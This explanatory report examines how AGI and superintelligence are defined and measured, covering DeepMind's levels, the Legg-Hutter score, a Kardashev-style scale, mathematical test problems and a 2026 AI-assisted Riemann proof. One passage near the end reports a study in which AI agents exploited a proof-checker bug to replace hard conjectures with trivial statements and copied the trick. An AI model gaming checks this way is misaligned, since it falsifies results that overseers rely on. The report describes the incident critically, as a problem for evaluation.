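# Telling artificial general intelligence from superintelligence by the problems an AI can solve

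## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what a test problem can show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all such tasks. There is no accepted test for either. For decades people have illustrated the difference with single feats, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers) or discovering new materials, and in 2026 AI performed several of these feats. Whether such a feat is evidence of AGI, superintelligence or neither depends on the definitions and on elementary logic.

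### Definitions and where they differ

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which compares nine definitions of artificial general intelligence, traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel spread the term among computer scientists from 2001, using it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and later definitions differ on both.

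OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This sets a higher bar than matching humans, and it measures paid work rather than mental ability. Morris and colleagues liked this measure but pointed out that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. They also objected that legal or social barriers might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. OpenAI now relies on this definition less than it used to. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, its chief executive, Altman (2026), repeated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone and warned about a handful of companies controlling superintelligence, but did not define AGI.

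The philosopher Nick Bostrom is usually cited for the definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives an early version, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community do not qualify because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the wording that most people now repeat, "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...".

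These definitions vary along two scales. Depth is how well a system does a given task compared with humans, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Morris and colleagues use this distinction to define five levels of depth, and they insist that AGI needs both depth and breadth. A model that can attempt anything but is often wrong has breadth without enough depth.

Depth also needs a comparison group, and definitions vary widely in the group they use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets AGI at roughly the median human and superintelligence above large organisations of experts. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AGI with a well-educated adult. Forecasters also disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one definition that measures AI against a typical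 human in most professions and a stricter one that measures it against domain experts. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) collected about nineteen definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. One of these, from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, puts AGI at the point where an AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers sets the highest bar, defining superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

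A percentile means little unless the comparison group is specified. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's written English with that of fluent writers. By that rule, "median" performance in research mathematics means the level of the median mathematician, not the median adult, who cannot do research mathematics.

Breadth causes a separate difficulty because AI systems have uneven abilities, which people in the field call a "jagged" profile. Hendrycks and colleagues split cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological model of human intelligence, and gave each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57 percent overall, with full marks in reading and writing and in mathematics up to calculus, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The total score hides these differences.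 Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia.

Some researchers think that distinguishing AGI from superintelligence rests on a mistaken belief that humans are general intelligences. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes "general" to mean able to learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans don't meet that standard, since no one can learn to estimate a face from a voice recording, which software already does. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, therefore argues that a truly general AI would already exceed us, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also doubt that humans are general, but they conclude that AI should specialise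 and that the ability to aim for is learning to beat humans at anything important. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only from his very demanding definition of "general". In the ordinary sense, which takes a person as the model of generality, AGI and superintelligence remain distinct. But the dispute does show how much depends on the definition of "general", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a point when they say that the shared term gives a false impression of agreement.

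### Narrow and general, human-level and superhuman

Depth and breadth together make a table with four cells.

| | Narrow (one task or field) | General (most cognitive tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level | Software that flags abusive comments about as well as a skilled person | AGI. Disputed example: OpenAI's Astra model of September 2026 |
| Superhuman | AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein better than the top scientists can | ASI. No agreed example |

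The narrow examples come from Morris and colleagues. The Astra entry reflects OpenAI's statement, when it released the model, that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told the science journalist George Musser that it did nothing he could not do himself, only faster (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, 2026). His complaint is about depth, which is an odd objection to a claim of AGI, because doing what a capable person does is more or less what the term means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser also interviewed, remarked that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Those models would fall outside the table above, because they were broad but well below human level at most things.

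Real systems improve unevenly across tasks. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while still weaker than people at others. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. A superhuman result in one field is therefore what one would expect from a narrow system, an uneven system on the way to AGI, an AGI or a superintelligence.

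Companies have begun to use "superintelligence" for single fields. The startup Harmonic, unlike its larger competitors, is aiming for "mathematical superintelligence" rather than AGI, The Decoder reported in *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). Massachusetts-based Lila Sciences says it is building "scientific superintelligence". In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85 percent of difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

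The 21 physicians in that comparison were generalists, and the study barred them from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised these restrictions because such resources define modern practice. So the AI outperformed a particular group of doctors under conditions in which doctors don't normally work. A hospital's specialists with a library might have done far better than 20 percent.

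Even if the system did beat every living doctor at diagnosis, it would belong in the lower left cell with AlphaFold. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires virtually all domains, and a term like "mathematical superintelligence" drops that requirement while keeping the prestige of the word. On the standard definitions, superintelligence also comes after AGI or along with it, but a firm could reach "mathematical superintelligence" first, with what this report calls a narrow superhuman system, one that cannot book a train ticket.

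### Conjecture, proof and Lean

Many of the best-known test problems are mathematical, largely because mathematics has unusually clear standards for success. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. No number of examples is enough to prove it. Computers had confirmed trillions of cases of the Riemann hypothesis, but it remained a conjecture until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026.

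A proof is a chain of steps that ends in the statement being proved, where each step follows logically from axioms or earlier results. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. Other mathematicians then check the argument, which can take years for a long proof, and they sometimes miss mistakes.

In a formal proof, a person or machine writes every definition and step in a programming language with fixed rules, so that a computer can check the whole proof. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the most used language of this kind and also the program that does the checking. Its small core, the kernel, tests each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, which makes it useful for AI, since a language model can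 produce an argument that reads smoothly but has a hole in it. According to Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, a notice of a gift to the organisation that develops Lean, the firm's model Aristotle uses Lean to verify its answers. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Aristotle reached gold-medal standard with solutions that a computer had checked in full. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same standard that year with solutions in ordinary prose.

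Lean cannot confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one, and the kernel will accept the proof anyway. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

A test problem is a specific feat that someone names in advance as a sign that AI has reached some level. If people chose the feat afterward, they could always pick whatever the machine happened to do well. Someone may propose a feat as necessary for the level, meaning that every system at the level can do it. In that case a failure rules the level out, but a success doesn't show that the system has reached it. Or they may propose the feat as sufficient, meaning that no system below the level can do it, so one success is enough. Often a feat is neither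 necessary nor sufficient, but systems at the level are more likely to succeed than systems below it, so a success is evidence that the system has reached the level.

Ordinary tasks make good necessary tests for AGI. Morris and colleagues observe that one need only find things that people can typically do and a system cannot to show that the system falls short. Showing that a system has reached AGI is much harder. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of them may count against a system, but doubt that passing all five would be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly treat test datasets as usually necessary and not sufficient.

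Proving the Riemann hypothesis is clearly not necessary for AGI, because no human has managed it in more than 160 years. It is also not sufficient for superintelligence by definition alone, because the definition covers virtually all domains and one theorem lies in only one. It would be sufficient only with the further premise that no system could prove the hypothesis without also being able to do nearly everything else. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar claim about language, which he calls "AGI-complete" because predicting the next word well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities. Musser notes that people are different, since some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

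With evidence the size of the shift matters, and probability theory gives it exactly:

odds after the success = odds before × (chance of success for a system at the level ÷ chance of success for a system below it)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is general. She expects a general system to solve a certain problem 50 percent of the time and a narrow one 5 percent of the time. A success is then 10 times as likely from a general system, and seeing one raises her estimate to about 71 percent. If she had first learned that a narrow program solved similar problems, she might have put the narrow system's chance at 40 percent instead of 5. A success would then be 1.25 times as likely from a general system, and would raise her estimate to only about 24 percent. It is therefore reasonable to treat a feat as weaker evidence of generality after a narrow program has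 performed it, although Hendrycks and colleagues' complaint that AGI acts as "a constantly moving goalpost" is sometimes fair.

Mathematicians have used such machines before. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved in 1976 that they are. They compiled a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, which means there is no such map. People devised the strategy, and the program worked through the cases. Many mathematicians disliked a proof that no person could read to the end, and their unease lasted until 2005, when Georges Gonthier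 completed a formal version in Coq, a proof checker older than Lean.

The second precedent comes closer to a machine finding a proof by itself. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "true" and "false". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether one can recover all of it from three laws: that the order of terms in a sum does not matter, that their grouping does not matter, and the equation

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

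where + stands for "or" and n for "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and his students tried the problem without success. In October 1996 EQP, a program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found a proof after about eight days of searching. It had some help. Steve Winker had already shown that the answer would be yes if a certain weaker condition held, and the condition was what EQP derived. McCune also chose the settings for the search. Still, the decisive steps were the program's, and the proof was short enough for people to verify by hand.

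EQP, a program that manipulated equations and could not read a sentence, solved an open problem that had defeated Tarski. Anyone who in 1990 had considered solving that problem sufficient for general intelligence would have had to call EQP generally intelligent. People who can prove hard theorems can nearly always also hold a conversation and learn a card game, so a proof is good evidence of a person's other abilities. EQP had no such other abilities. A proof from a general-purpose language model is better evidence of general intelligence, since the same model also does other things. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite findings that many abilities of AI systems rise together as developers use more computing power for training. How much better the evidence is depends on the details of the case, and four questions cover most of them.

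- Which humans did the AI outdo? The answer should give the people's skill, their number, the time they had and the tools they could use. The tools are a real complication, because people with better ones set a higher bar, and Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target for that reason.
- How much human help did it have? People may choose the problem, supply a key step as Winker did, or pick the one good answer out of a thousand bad ones, and the last of these is easily missed in an announcement.
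- How did anyone check the result? Lean can settle whether a proof is valid, but a new material has to exist in a laboratory and behave as predicted, and a piece of office work usually depends on someone's judgement.
- How far does the skill extend beyond the task? A system might solve other problems of the same type, or problems across its field, or unrelated problems in other fields, and it matters whether it can do so without engineers rebuilding it each time.

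## Google DeepMind's levels and its bar for superintelligence

Researchers at Google DeepMind have written two of the most detailed accounts of where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. *Levels of AGI* (2023) compares an AI with individual people and grades it by percentile. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, revised in November) compares superintelligence with an organisation of tens of thousands of experts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, is an author of both.

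### The levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that people could measure systems against, so they first set some conditions for it. The definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works inside, so consciousness is irrelevant. It should cover mental tasks but not physical ones, and the mental tasks must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system qualifies once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it. The tasks should also resemble things that people value in real life, although these are often harder to score than a standard AI test.

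The levels themselves form a grid.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work behind a software interface |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
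| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; a system here would be a superintelligence |

The examples date from September 2023. A revision two years later kept them and renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso". The empty cells therefore don't reliably show what AI can do now. However, Genewein and colleagues still wrote in November 2026 that current models were superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

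A general system gets the highest level whose standard it meets on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some of them. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so overall they were at Level 1. The rule also places older definitions of AGI on the scale. Legg's definition, a machine that can do what people typically do, fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most paid work, which fits Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. Any forecast of AGI, including those by Legg and by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, depends on which definition the forecaster has in mind.

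AlphaFold shows why the grid needs two dimensions. Its skill at predicting protein shapes puts it at Level 5 for depth, but it can do nothing else, so it stays in the narrow column. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is in the same column at Level 4. Morris and colleagues don't explain the lower level, but AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Genewein and colleagues call both programs superhuman in their domains but don't count either as a superintelligence, because each is limited to one domain.

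A machine that beats people at a fixed task may also fail when the task changes. In *Universal Intelligence*, a 2007 paper on measuring machine intelligence, Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

The percentiles look more exact than they are. Morris and colleagues say to compare AI with skilled adults, but they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, and most people aren't illustrators. The top two levels, Exceptional and Superhuman, also become the same in very small fields. If only 50 people in the world have some skill, an AI has to beat all 50 to beat 99 percent of them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions,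 likewise finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects more broadly that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a well-defined comparison group. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison that has no place in a theory of intelligence. Restricting the group to skilled adults answers part of the objection but doesn't settle which tools those adults may use. Morris and colleagues leave that open. They suggest that the answer may vary by task, since the fair comparison for a self-driving car today is a driver with modern safety aids.

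The largest omission is a benchmark. Morris and colleagues don't propose one or say which tasks it should include or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, because generally intelligent people also fail at some tasks. They do say that the benchmark should keep changing and that testers should be free to add new tasks. Google DeepMind has since published a cognitive framework for measurement, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). But no independent body decides how the levels or the tests should change. Google DeepMind both wrote the levels and builds AI systems, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that choosing benchmarks and certifying results remain tied to the company.

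### Generality in degrees

The grid has six rows for depth and only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality also comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. They propose six grades:

- G.0: no ability in any domain.
- G.1: one task, with no transfer even to closely related ones.
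- G.2: a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic.
- G.4: most domains of human thought.
- G.5: all of them.

On the finer scale, AlphaGo gets G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3. This scale separates systems that the grid groups together. AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, so by the wording of the grades it should get G.2, but Morris and colleagues list it in the grid beside the single-purpose AlphaFold. The grid puts ChatGPT in the general column, although G.3 is well short of fully general.

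Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) had earlier dealt with the same problem in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* by adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general. The column begins with a system that outperforms 90 percent of skilled adults in one domain and is at least as good as an unskilled person at nearly everything else. In later stages, the system reaches expert level on more tasks, first about a fifth of those in everyday life and work and then about 90 percent.

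The objection applies more to the grid than to the definition behind it, since a range of tasks can be large or small. Neither the grid nor the G scale makes plain that breadth can't be measured until someone sets the depth, meaning how well the system must do each task. Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks. It matches the median skilled adult on 80 of them, reaches the 90th percentile on 45, and beats every human on 12. Its breadth is 80, 45 or 12 percent, depending on the standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require "mastery" at G.2 but only successful operation at G.3 and G.4, so a system could move up their scale by doing more tasks less well.

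### The Legg-Hutter score

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum. They take the idea from a formula in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). That paper informally describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the formula expresses each part of that description mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to them with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices and changes the guess. Chess, a job interview or a research project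 would fit the same scheme, but with a more complicated environment.

The score adds up the agent's results over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards across every environment a computer could produce, with each reward halved once for every bit of K(μ). Simple environments therefore count for far more than complicated ones.

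A toy version with only three environments, of 2, 5 and 10 bits, weighted 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024, shows the effect. A generalist that earns half the possible reward in each scores about 0.141. A specialist that is perfect in the 10-bit environment and earns nothing elsewhere scores 0.001. Such a low score would be desirable for AlphaFold, whose task takes far more than 10 bits to describe. But a specialist that is perfect in the 2-bit environment and earns nothing in the others scores 0.25, which is higher than the generalist's score.

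So the weighting matters a great deal, but its justification is disputed. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the shortest program. If a task's shortest program is 20 bits longer in one language than in another, its weight is about a million times smaller in the first. Theorists often dismiss this dependence because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of language may matter in practice.

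Nobody can compute the score exactly, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a working test and offered an approximation. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score, is also incomputable. Genewein and colleagues place it at the far end of their continuum, above any superintelligence anyone could build.

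They use the formula to argue that intelligence rises by degrees, with no natural break at the human level, and that a sensible measure should get broader as one adds tasks. They don't use it to rate real systems. For anyone who thinks "all computable tasks" is too wide for comparisons with people, they suggest limiting the set to tasks of present and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant but less universal, because someone would have to decide what interests humans.

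### Twenty thousand experts with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues mark two rough positions on this continuum. The first is AGI, which performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, which isn't quite right, because Competent AGI has to match the median among people who have the skill each task requires.

The bar for superintelligence is far higher. Morris and colleagues required a system only to outperform every individual, but under the newer definition it must outperform large groups of experts in virtually all domains. This includes large organisations, which Bostrom did not accept as superintelligences. Genewein and colleagues specify that the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of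 2010, and that it should do so in at most a tenth of the time.

Ten years of work by 20,000 experts comes to 200,000 expert-years, or 5,000 forty-year careers. The AI has to do better in about one year. The definition allows a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. With a million copies, each would have to contribute the equivalent of a fifth of an expert-year, assuming the copies can divide the problem and combine their results. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question which problems a large group of human-level AIs could solve that no member could solve alone.

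The speed condition is hard to apply to tasks that require more than thinking. A study of how a drug affects patients after ten years takes ten years, whoever runs it. Genewein and colleagues list this as a limit on any superintelligence, because some experiments are too complex to simulate and must run in real time. So either "virtually all tasks" must exclude such work, or the factor of ten must apply only to the thinking involved.

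The 2010 date keeps the human baseline fixed as people's tools improve. Without it, the experts could, in the extreme case, build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, so no AI could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. The year falls just before the rise of deep learning, so the experts also start without AlphaFold or language models.

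However, the definition sets a cutoff date for the humans but not for the AI, which can draw on everything that scientists have published since. If the AI proves a theorem with a method that mathematicians found in 2018, those mathematicians deserve credit for some of its lead over the 2010 team. A stricter comparison would either give both sides the same publications or estimate how much the later work contributed.

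Genewein and colleagues considered another definition and rejected it. Under the "human obsolescence" standard, an AI is superintelligent when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. One advantage is that nobody has to imagine a team from 2010. But people may still improve an AI's results long after it can beat them on its own, so this standard could set a much higher bar. They also think the name could mislead, because even if humans could contribute no useful thinking, the AI would still need people to use it for things they find worthwhile.

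A system at expert level in every field, but above it in none, would be much more capable than the median human and much less capable than 20,000 experts. Genewein and colleagues say that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI on the continuum, but they make no finer distinctions. The levels do have names for this region, so the same system can get different labels under the two accounts.

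| Imagined system | Morris and colleagues | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the median skilled adult on most tasks | Competent AGI | AGI |
| Matches experts in every field, exceeds them in none | Expert AGI | Between AGI and ASI |
| Beats every individual at nearly everything, but loses to large organisations | ASI | Below the bar for ASI |
| Beats 20,000 experts at nearly everything, in a tenth of the time | ASI | ASI |
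| Beats every human at one task only | Superhuman narrow AI | Neither |

The third row matters most in practice. A company with such a system could truthfully announce a superintelligence under its laboratory's 2023 definition but not under the 2026 one.

### Putting numbers on the bar

A statistician could define "reliably outperforms" and "virtually all tasks" exactly, and *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) offers formulas that would provide much of that definition. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they can use. It runs from fixed office automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4 and superintelligence at level 5.

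To apply it, one sorts tasks into families and gives every attempt a score between 0 and 1. The AI and a team of experts do the same tasks. For each family one then calculates a standardized margin:

margin = (AI's mean score − experts' mean score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

where n is the number of tasks in the family and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two sides, task by task. The AI passes the family if its margin reaches a threshold fixed in advance, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Roughly speaking, a margin of 2 is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead. Coverage is the number of families that the AI passes, divided by the number of families.

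Here are four invented families with 25 tasks each, so that √n is 5.

| Task family | AI's mean | Experts' mean | s | Margin | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10.0 | Yes |
| Drafting contracts | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.5 | No |
| Planning experiments | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.5 | No |
| Managing a building project | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.25 | −3.0 | No |

For theorems, the lead is 0.50, and dividing it by 0.05 (0.25 ÷ 5) gives 10. Coverage is one family out of four, or 0.25. Chojecki requires at least 0.95 for superintelligence, so this system falls far short.

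An average would have hidden this. The AI's mean score over the four families is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the experts, and its average margin is 2.25, which is above the threshold. The theorems account for both the higher mean and the above-threshold margin. Coverage gives the AI no extra credit for winning one family by a huge margin, and a measure needs this property when systems have uneven abilities.

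Chojecki also requires a system to pass every family, which makes the figure of 0.95 redundant, as he acknowledges. On its own, 0.95 would let a system fail one family in twenty, which seems a better translation of "virtually all". The scale has other conditions, including that the system keeps improving itself and competes with experts on cost. An AI could therefore outdo experts everywhere and still miss level 5 because it was too expensive.

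The margin measures how sure one can be that there is a lead, but it indicates little about the lead's size. If the contract family had 45 tasks instead of 25, with the same means and the same s, its margin would rise from 1.5 to 2.0. With 400 tasks, even experiment planning would pass, on a lead of 0.02. This weakness matters particularly for superintelligence, which should be far better than the experts, so the rule also needs a minimum lead. If the rule required a lead of at least 0.20 and subtracted 0.20 from the lead before dividing, theorem proving would still pass with a margin of 6, but the contract family would fail no matter how many tasks were added.

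Chojecki has both sides work under identical constraints, but the constraints must also differ to match the bar in *From AGI to ASI*. The 20,000 experts would get ten years and the technology of 2010, and the AI would get one year.

### Whether anyone could run the comparison

Nobody could run it in full, because each task would take 200,000 expert-years and the 100 tasks in the example would take 20 million. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per expert-year, that is $20 billion a task and $2 trillion altogether. The organisers would also have to find people who know nothing discovered in their fields since 2010. Genewein and colleagues call the groups hypothetical, and they evidently didn't mean the description as a protocol.

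A smaller experiment could give a problem to teams of five, fifty and five hundred people and extrapolate from the results. But the extrapolation may be a poor guide to how 20,000 people would perform, since they would organise themselves quite differently. Historical records are another substitute. For a problem that has stayed open for decades, such as the Riemann hypothesis, there is a rough record of how much effort people have put in without solving it. Using this evidence avoids the cost of hiring anyone, but it exists only for the kind of problem on which people keep records, and it covers one family of tasks at a time.

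Genewein and colleagues write that designing a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem, and that the field may soon face an "evaluation crisis". Evaluators can't compare an AI's answers with human solutions when no human has solved the problem, and people can't check superhuman work fast enough. They see two ways forward. Developers could automate test writing, for instance by having AI systems set problems for one another. Or they could give an AI an open-ended goal that seems to require general intelligence, such as advancing science, and measure how far it gets. Feedback on such a goal is sparse, so the results would be slow and noisy.

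AI agents can also cheat on automated tests. In a 2026 study, Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. When the problems became difficult, one agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial statement, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. Anyone relying on the checker's scores would have wrongly concluded that the agents' mathematical ability had suddenly jumped.

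A line drawn on a continuum is useful if anyone with the right instrument can tell which side something lies on, and if people can base decisions on it. For example, meteorologists call a tropical storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 119 kilometres an hour, even though the air behaves no differently at 118. There is no comparable instrument for intelligence yet. The Legg-Hutter score would provide a single number if anyone could calculate it, but two systems with very different strengths could get the same score, and for many decisions those strengths matter more.

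Genewein and colleagues reply that they don't need an exact line. Their subject is how AI might develop after AGI, whether through more computing power, new methods, large groups of agents or AI that improves AI. To discuss these routes, they only need AGI and superintelligence to be clearly different, as a median human is from 20,000 coordinated experts. That is a fair answer for a report about long-term research, but it wouldn't satisfy two companies whose contract changes when one of them reaches superintelligence, because they would be arguing about a system somewhere between the two levels.

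## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about how evenly prime numbers occur, and until 2026 it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The proof is correct, but Musk's conclusion doesn't follow from it.

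### What the hypothesis says and why it was hard

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that can't be divided exactly by any whole number except 1 and itself. There are eight primes up to 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19) and 25 up to 100. They thin out in a predictable way. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near one million about one in 14 is prime. Adding up these densities up to x gives an estimate of how many primes there are in that range.

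| x | Primes up to x | Estimate | Error | Limit on the error if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,229 | 1,246 | 17 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 550 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | 5,762,209 | 754 | 7,329 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 455,052,511 | 455,055,615 | 3,104 | 91,617 |

The hypothesis amounts to claiming that the estimate stays this good however large x gets. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is always below √x × ln x ÷ 8π once x reaches 2,657. The last column uses that formula. The square root matters most, because chance produces errors of a similar size. In a million coin tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 500,000 by about 500, which is half the square root of a million. So if the hypothesis is true, primes deviate from their average about as little as random numbers would.

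Riemann himself put it in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function contains information about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied its zeros, the values of s at which the function equals 0. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. Each of these adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If the zero's real part is β, the wave grows roughly like x^β. Riemann conjectured that β is always 1/2. A single zero with real part 0.9 would eventually produce errors that grow like x^0.9, so for a 100-digit x the error would have about 90 digits instead of about 50.

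Computers had confirmed trillions of cases, but that could not prove the hypothesis, because a pattern among the primes can hold up to very large numbers and then fail. The estimate in the table is too high in every row and for every other x that anyone has checked. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low, and the first such x probably has more than 300 digits.

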